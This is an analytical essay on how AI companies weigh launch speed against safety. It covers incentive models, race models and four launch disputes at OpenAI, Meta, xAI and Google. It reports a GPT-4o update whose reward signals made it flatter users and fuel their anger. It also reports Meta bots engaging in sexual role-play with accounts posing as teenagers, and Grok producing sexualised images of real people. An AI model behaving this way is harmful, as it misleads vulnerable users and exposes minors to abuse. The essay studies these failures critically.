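In theory, the simplest remedy is to weaken the bonus for shipping. The company would lose some of the extra effort the bonus encouraged, and a startup with six months of money left may need that effort to survive.

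### Nobody gets credit for a problem that never happened

The model assumes that the company wants prevention and knows what it is worth, but companies may also fail to learn its value. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies, carried out over about a decade in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars, to explain why programmes to improve how companies work so often fail. Managers neglected prevention even though the problems were not ethical ones but broken machines and late designs, which hurt the company itself.

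Repenning and Sterman found that what they call the capability trap starts when a team falls behind its target. People work longer hours, and when there are no more hours they cut maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, because the machines don't break down straight away and a programmer can manage without documentation for a while. Months later the breakdowns begin, the team falls further behind, and it cuts the preventive work again.

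When pressure raises output, managers overestimate how much their staff had been slacking. Suppose a manager pressures a team and gets the equivalent of six more productive hours per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. The manager can't see where the hours came from and concludes that the staff had been slacking by six hours, three times the true figure. Because the pressure seemed to work, the manager will use it again.

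Promotions make the habit permanent. The companies rewarded people who rescued failing projects at the last minute, and over time these people filled the senior posts and favoured others like themselves. One project leader said this was how he had risen. Staff who had quietly prevented a crisis had no rescue to cite. Engineers also learned to hide bad news, and at one company they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

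Companies can escape the trap. At BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a programme to do more preventive maintenance. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Managers had expected results to get worse before they improved, because they had played a game that simulated the whole cycle in a few hours.

Safety teams at AI companies find it harder to show that their work helps than the engineers in Lima did. A refinery has hundreds of pumps that often fail, and the company pays for each failure, so it can see the benefit of better maintenance in its own records. An AI company may launch a particular kind of product only once, and if nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the safety team prevented a disaster or delayed the launch needlessly.

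### Who has to prove what

A product team can use its sales forecast and the price of another month of tests to calculate what a delay would cost. That figure may be wrong, but it looks solid, and the loss begins immediately. The safety team has only an estimate of something that might happen, often to people whose losses the company will never have to pay for. If the company launches by default, the safety team has to produce the evidence for a delay, and uncertainty about the harm favours launching.

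A former intern told Ali and colleagues that to slow the spread of content on a platform, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He never saw evidence that strong. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, it likewise gave good results in user tests more weight than some testers' feeling that something was off. It withdrew the update within days.

A company could reverse the default and make the product team show that a product is safe enough. Frontier safety frameworks do this for a few severe risks by requiring safeguards before release. Nobody can prove that a product will do no harm, so applying this rule to every risk would let safety teams win many disputes before anyone looked at the evidence, as product teams do under the usual default.

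### A $4 million delay

An invented example shows how much a launch decision can depend on who pays. A company is about to launch a chatbot with a memory. The safety team wants to rebuild the storage so that the chatbot forgets what users say about their health, which would delay the launch and cost the company $4 million. The change would reduce the chance of a leak that does $500 million of total harm from 3% to 1%.

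The delay cuts the risk by two percentage points, so it prevents 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million of expected harm. Someone who bore all the costs on both sides would pay $4 million to avoid $10 million, and would wait. (This leaves out whatever users lose by getting the product later.)

The company bears only part of the harm, through fines, compensation and lost customers. If its share is a fifth, waiting saves it $2 million and costs $4 million, so it launches. If its share is half, waiting saves it $5 million, so it waits. In general, the company gains by waiting when

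share of harm borne × reduction in risk × size of harm > cost of delay

With these numbers, the decision changes at a share of 40%. Stricter liability could push a company past that point without changing anyone's values.

Even when a company bears half the harm, a small change in the risk estimate can reverse its decision. Waiting pays only if the change cuts the risk by more than 1.6 percentage points. The safety team thinks it would cut the risk by 2 points. If the product manager persuades an executive that the reduction is nearer 1.5, the saving drops to $3.75 million and the company launches. No test could settle a difference that small before the launch date. An executive who insists on proof will in effect count the reduction as zero and launch, regardless of how much of the harm the company bears.

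Experience won't settle it either. Even without the change, 97 out of 100 such launches would go well, so a company that waits will most likely lose $4 million and see no leak. The result would look the same if the safety team had been wrong. Over 100 similar products, the delays would cost $400 million and prevent about two leaks, which would have cost $1 billion in total. The company would know about the one leak that still happened but couldn't identify the two it had prevented.

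Now suppose the company does bear half the harm, so it should wait, but it leaves the decision to a product manager who gets a $50,000 bonus for launching on time. A leak would cost the manager perhaps $200,000 in pay and future prospects. Launching on time makes a leak two percentage points more likely, which is an expected cost to the manager of $4,000. Launching therefore leaves the manager $46,000 better off on average and the company $1 million worse off. The manager would hesitate only if a leak would cost them $2.5 million, or more if they expected to be in another job by the time anyone discovered it.

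Passing the decision to a vice-president helps only if the vice-president's bonus doesn't depend on the same date. The product manager would also still describe the risk to the vice-president, and could truthfully call it speculative. Some managers who care about users would surely give up the $46,000. If the company dropped the bonus for meeting the date, waiting would no longer cost the manager anything, and the $4,000 would be a small reason to wait.

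## What does competition between companies add?

Dropping the bonus for meeting the launch date would change little if the product manager didn't choose the date. Suppose the chief executive hears that a rival will release a chatbot with memory in June, and orders a launch in May. When the safety team asks for the storage to be rebuilt, the product manager is not free to agree and refuses, which looks to the safety team like another defeat by the product team.

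In interviews, safety staff can easily misidentify whether a product manager or the executives chose speed over safety, because few of them are present when executives set the launch date. Better evidence comes from what happens when the safety team appeals over the product manager's head. If executives sometimes take its side, they have not settled the matter in advance, but if they refuse every time because of the same rival, they have already chosen speed and the two teams are only arguing about how to use the remaining time. Google's leaders were under this kind of competitive pressure when they rushed out the Bard chatbot in 2023 to answer ChatGPT. More authority would help a safety team against a stubborn product manager, but much less against a chief executive who expects to lose the market by waiting.

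Competition also changes the calculation in the example of the $4 million delay. Suppose that customers who leave for the rival during the delay cost the company another $8 million. Waiting now costs $12 million and still prevents only $10 million of expected harm, so the company would launch even if it had to pay for all the harm. But the rival gains the $8 million, so it is not a loss to society. Society is still better off with the delay if the rival's chatbot is safe, but if that chatbot has the same flaw, the customers who switch are no safer and the delay prevents less harm than the safety team hoped.

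### A race that nobody wants to end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how far rivalry could reduce safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model as a game between *n* companies racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company has a capability *c*, its speed without precautions. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

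A company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the company doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next company by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will overtake if the first figure is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

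*s* = *d* / *e*

or 1, if *d*/*e* is more than 1. With a gap of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%.

More rivals raise the risk of disaster because they narrow the average gap between the top two companies. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* companies, which is a third for two companies and a sixth for five. With total enmity, going from two companies to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

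More knowledge also makes things worse. If no company knows any capability, including its own, each one settles on a safety level of 1/*n*, and the chance of disaster is 50% with two companies and 80% with five. If companies can see the gap in capability between them, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one that is barely ahead has to give up almost all its precautions. With two companies, the gap is less than a half in three out of four races.

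A newer model suggests the opposite about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is probably because a firm that has agreed to slow down needs to see that the other is doing so too. Knowing a rival's position can make firms more reckless in a single race, but it can also help them keep a long-running agreement to slow down.

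Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that one winner takes everything. This fits the race for the most capable AI models better than it fits the chatbot's memory, because the company that launches memory second will still have customers. Their model also treats each company as a single player, with no safety team or product team. Top management chooses *s*, and that choice limits what the two teams can win from each other.

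People seem to behave somewhat like the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices came partly from a taste for risk, but also from a fear of falling behind and from what their opponent did. The game was stylised, though, and executives with lawyers and a reputation to protect may be more cautious.

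### When rivals can afford to wait

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. It helps if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful (shared upside) and all lose a lot when nobody is (shared downside). It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when the others are not (low exposure) and gains little by being careless when the others are careful (low advantage). Companies are also more likely to cooperate if they expect the others to do so (high trust).

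Trust between companies is not enough to keep them testing if the payoffs favor launching. In an invented example, two companies can each spend another month on tests or launch now. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both launch, each gets 1. If only one launches, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Even a company that is certain its rival will test does better by launching, because it gets 4 instead of 3.

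Now suppose customers punish careless launches, so launching alone is worth only 2. If a company thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from testing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from launching. It should test if *p* is above a half. If testing alone is also worth 0.5 instead of 0, the company should test if *p* is above a third.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought some companies might misjudge these payoffs, for instance by caring too much about being ahead of a rival and too little about their own results. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racers overestimate the prize and forget that their own speed makes opponents race. Better information would help companies that make these mistakes, but not a company whose rival really is taking its customers.

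### Less time for tests

A company under pressure from rivals can save time by shortening its safety tests, without anyone formally overruling the safety team. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

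The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now normally allowed days for safety tests, down from months, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

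That answer is at least partly right, since software can repeat in hours what once took people weeks. GPT-4 was also a bigger step than many later releases, so six months may be a generous baseline. But some evidence takes time to gather, however good the software is. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A company that releases a model every few months therefore has to make release decisions without the results.

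The press accounts rely mostly on unnamed insiders and do not establish who chose the dates. City AM attributes the hurry to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2024, said he had disagreed with the company's leadership over its safety strategy. His complaint fits a decision by leadership better than a product team winning a dispute.

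### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In 2023 Anthropic tried to settle this choice in advance by promising to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It hoped the promise would make its staff treat safeguards as a launch requirement. Anthropic says this partly worked. To comply with its policy, it built more accurate filters for dangerous chemical and biological material, and in May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to the relevant models.

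In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to meet a fixed safety standard regardless of what other companies do. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for such AI include ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal work and published risk reports, but it does not guarantee that it will meet that standard.

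The company still promises, in two situations, to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. In the race model, too, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and the danger is greatest when the race is close.

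Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also gave more practical reasons. Its tests could no longer show that biological risks were low, but they did not show that the risks were high either, which left it with a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the best-resourced state hackers, might also be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND called that protection "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors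 are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. He also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot keep one. A commenter in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion on the forum LessWrong recalled employees saying that the policy would change as they learned more, but never that it depended on rivals adopting something similar. In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic has issued three more versions, all within about three months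 of releasing that one.

Anthropic's reasoning may be correct and still be dangerous if every developer follows it. Each can say that pausing would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, and if they all believe this, nobody pauses. Whether a particular developer is right depends on how close its rivals are and how much less careful they would be, and a company that wants to launch is a poor judge of both.

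The change also weakens Anthropic's safety staff in disputes. They could once point to a rule that required a safeguard before launch. For much of the future work, they now have a published roadmap of goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress in public. It also notes that this work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

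### Asking everyone to slow down

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

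Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His new worries were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

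Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Admitting evaluators takes a company little time, so it risks little by going first. Evaluators also let rivals check whether the company keeps its promises, which builds the trust that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered necessary. A company that slows down loses far more time, and neither chief executive offered to do so alone.

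Competition law might prevent companies from pausing together, because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support. President Trump first responded by calling fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The White House later backed steps similar to the embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation that would bind every frontier developer.

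Some critics doubted that the companies were as helpless as they claimed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, did not think the industry should police itself. He agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Under both the race model and Anthropic's own policy, the leader has more room than anyone else to slow down.

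Companies have also stopped or delayed work without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because of its cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI stopped training the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*, and it has cancelled another, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can evidently hold back one model when the danger is specific and its leaders believe it is real. Slowing down every model for years while a rival does not is a much larger sacrifice, which no leading developer has volunteered to make.

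## What happened when teams objected to particular launches?

Parts of four disputes over launches, at OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google, have become public. This happened because the product caused trouble or employees talked to reporters, so the cases can show how objections fail but not how often they fail. The evidence is uneven, because OpenAI published its own account and a court released some of Meta's emails, while most of the xAI account comes from anonymous sources.

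### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In the last stage of training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.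 Together they seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests of those on a small share of users. Four employees said one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

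The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members try out each new model by talking to it. One member said the team thought HH felt off, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

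Both versions could be true if the team used the word "sycophancy" in chat and wrote something vaguer in its test results. The wording may have mattered because an executive can't do much with "slightly off", whereas OpenAI's models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy under its published rules.

OpenAI does not say who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and the employees' accounts match this explanation.

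But the A/B test was badly suited to settling the argument. It measured whether people liked the answers and came back for more, and flattery can improve both results. A worse case of the problem might well have scored higher. OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that frequent use was a sign of benefit. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them.)

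A test for sycophancy would have given the objectors their own measurement to cite. Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots but had not yet made their work part of its pre-launch checks. Waiting for such a test would have done fairly little harm, since the previous version was still running and users would only have missed some improvements for a while.

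Users complained as soon as the update came out. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after completing the release.

The previous version, which OpenAI brought back from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept the older version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, and GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. This decision affected users for months instead of days, and there is no report that anyone on the Model Behavior team opposed it.

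Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH cannot account for most of these cases, because it was in use for only a few days. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team would have had a much stronger case in April. But the commercial pressure continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff because the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily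 users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes the episode as management overriding an internal team. That is fair for the testers, but OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers, and their job was to shape the chatbot's personality. Neither account mentions a safety team asking OpenAI to stop the launch. The formal safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so the people who ran them may have had nothing to object to.

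### Meta's companions and teenage users

In early 2024 Meta released chatbots meant partly for companionship. Users of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp can talk to Meta AI, the company's assistant, or to characters that other users created. The dispute was about whether these bots could take part in romantic or sexual role-play, and with whom.

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), which relies mostly on unnamed employees, traces a complaint that Meta's bots were too safe back to a contest at the 2023 Defcon hacking conference. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset about the team's caution. Meta loosened its limits and made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Staff warned that minors would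 be able to use the bots for sexual role-play and that adults could do the same with characters posing as minors.

Some objections are on record because New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal emails for a lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filing. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic bots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its companions to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

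They also had evidence from red-teaming. One employee wrote in an internal note that, in several examples, Meta AI broke its own rules within a few prompts, even after the tester claimed to be 13.

Zuckerberg appears to have made the main decisions, but the filing contains no messages that he wrote himself. In February 2024 an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and, like Sinha, to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted a policy "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversations for adults. In March another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

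The safety staff apparently got one request approved and another rejected within a few weeks. The approval did not do much good. When the Journal began testing in January 2025, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and adults could still find characters posing as minors. Either Zuckerberg's instruction was weaker than it appears from the employee's message, or Meta did not carry it out. Failing to carry it out would be a plain case of decoupling.

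Safety staff at Meta then proposed restricting companionship bots to older teenagers, but Zuckerberg at first vetoed the idea, according to employees and documents from the time. After the staff lobbied at length and recruited more senior executives, he agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teenage accounts from user-created bots. Meta AI stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over.

Safety and product staff were not always on opposite sides. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters report on Meta's internal chatbot rules, which run to more than 200 pages and permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

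Most of the restrictions came after outsiders got involved. Meta stopped teenage accounts from using Meta AI for sexual role-play after the Journal shared its findings, and deleted the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely until it has a new version. At the New Mexico trial the next month, the computer scientist Damon McCoy testified from internal documents that Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). The state won a $942 million judgment, although its summary of the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026), does not mention chatbots.

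Meta disputes most of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits for younger users. His reading of the February message is reasonable, but it does not address the parental controls. Meta also denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards, called the passages about children an error, and said the Journal's test conversations were so contrived that they were hypothetical.

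### Grok and photographs of real people

Elon Musk owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and the social network X. In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could tag Grok under somebody else's photograph and ask for changes, and Grok posted the result publicly. By the end of the month, users were asking Grok to undress real women and children.

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. The teams had reason to worry because X normally found images of child abuse by comparing them with a database of known ones, which would not include newly edited pictures. A person who worked on Grok's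 image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

It is much harder to establish who decided. Gold reported for CNN, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". One source said that in the weeks before the scandal, Musk made clear at a staff meeting that he disliked the restrictions on Grok's image generator. A second source said employees had raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself. These accounts suggest that he knew about the general concern but did not share it.

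X's safety teams struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact and had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* said many decisions about what to ship took place in a group chat with Musk and the whole company. If that is how xAI approved the image tools, an objection could fail without anyone formally rejecting it.

Devin Kim, an early xAI employee who rose to a leadership post, is suing the company. Carrier Management (2026) reports Kim's allegation that Musk expected appropriate safety tests but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those instructions. Kim had lost his job by September 2025, before the image tools reached X, so his allegation provides little evidence about that launch.

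The Washington Post's reporters obtained some internal documents, including a waiver that asked staff to accept work with sexual material and instructions telling Grok's companion characters to keep users talking. Two people also said that Musk had promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend in conversation with Grok. This evidence shows what the company was aiming for, but none of it records a decision about image editing. There is therefore no public evidence that anyone considered and rejected a safety team's request to delay this launch. xAI's safety team may have been too small to make such a request. It had only two or three members for most of 2025, and senior safety staff left in December.

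Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 images made over 11 days appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the tool to paying users. In mid-January it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). But the Post found that Americans could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app.

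Downloads of Grok's app, the measure Musk cared about, were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. An EU ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that existing European rules should already have helped prevent the scandal.

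Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. He said Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that if someone got around this by "adversarial hacking," the company would fix the fault immediately. Neither company answered the Post's detailed questions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build a filter that checks whether a picture contains a child. Such filters make the tool slower and more expensive to run, and they sometimes block harmless requests. Even so, the largest AI companies have generally accepted strict limits on editing pictures of people.

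### Google's Bard in 2023

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Employees who tried it beforehand were alarmed. Citing internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, Bloomberg reported in April that Bard had given potentially fatal advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. One employee had posted a message asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 colleagues saw it.

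Two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, formally objected to the release and recommended blocking it. According to two unnamed people quoted in The New York Times the same month, the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed that recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the assessment, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

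If the unnamed sources are right, a safety team's manager stopped the objection before any product executive had to answer it. By Gennai's account, the senior leaders saw a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written. Either way, the leaders seem to have made the decision without seeing a recommendation to stop. Google kept Bard running, improved it and renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

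### How the four disputes compare

| Launch | Could staff measure the problem? | Did they object in time? | Did the objection reach the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, but OpenAI had no test for it | Yes, just before release | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
| Meta's companions | Yes, by red-teaming | Yes, from around the first release | Yes, according to colleagues' messages |
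| Grok's image tools | Yes, by counting how often it complied | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Bard | Partly, by collecting dangerous answers | Yes, but after Google had announced it | Probably without the advice to stop |

A better test might have changed the result at OpenAI, where the decision-makers say they lacked hard evidence and have since accepted that the testers had noticed a real problem. It would probably have done less at Meta, because more data on how often a bot breaks a rule won't persuade an executive who wants a looser rule. Staff there could already demonstrate the fault, and the dispute was over how much sexual content the company should allow and who should have access to it.

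Late consultation, one of the main complaints in the interview studies, was not decisive in any of these cases. That may be because all four products were important enough for senior people to follow closely. When a team hears about a minor feature a week before launch, the story is unlikely to reach a newspaper or a court.

The clearest override was at Meta, where staff asked for parental controls, leaders refused, and the product went ahead without them. But this comes from one employee's description of what other people had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The evidence doesn't show a product manager personally defeating a safety team in any of the four cases. The product managers in the Meta story were passing on what Zuckerberg wanted.

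Three of the companies later did at least part of what the objectors had wanted, but after different delays. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing its update, xAI imposed its main restriction about three weeks after the flood of images began, and Meta took almost two years to remove teenagers' access to companions. The difference may reflect how visible each problem was. ChatGPT's users complained loudly about the flattery and Grok posted its pictures in public, while Meta's bots talked to teenagers in private. Meta's staff had their own red-teaming examples, but the company restricted Meta AI for teenagers only after a newspaper had run similar tests.

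## What happens to the teams and the people who object?

A safety team that loses an argument over one launch can try again at the next, as long as it still has staff, a budget and someone senior who will listen. AI companies have denied safety teams resources, broken them up and fired their members. Any of these can weaken a team in every later dispute, even if no one overrides its objections.

### A fifth of the computing power

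In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers need computing power for almost every experiment, so this promise probably mattered more to them than the salary budget.

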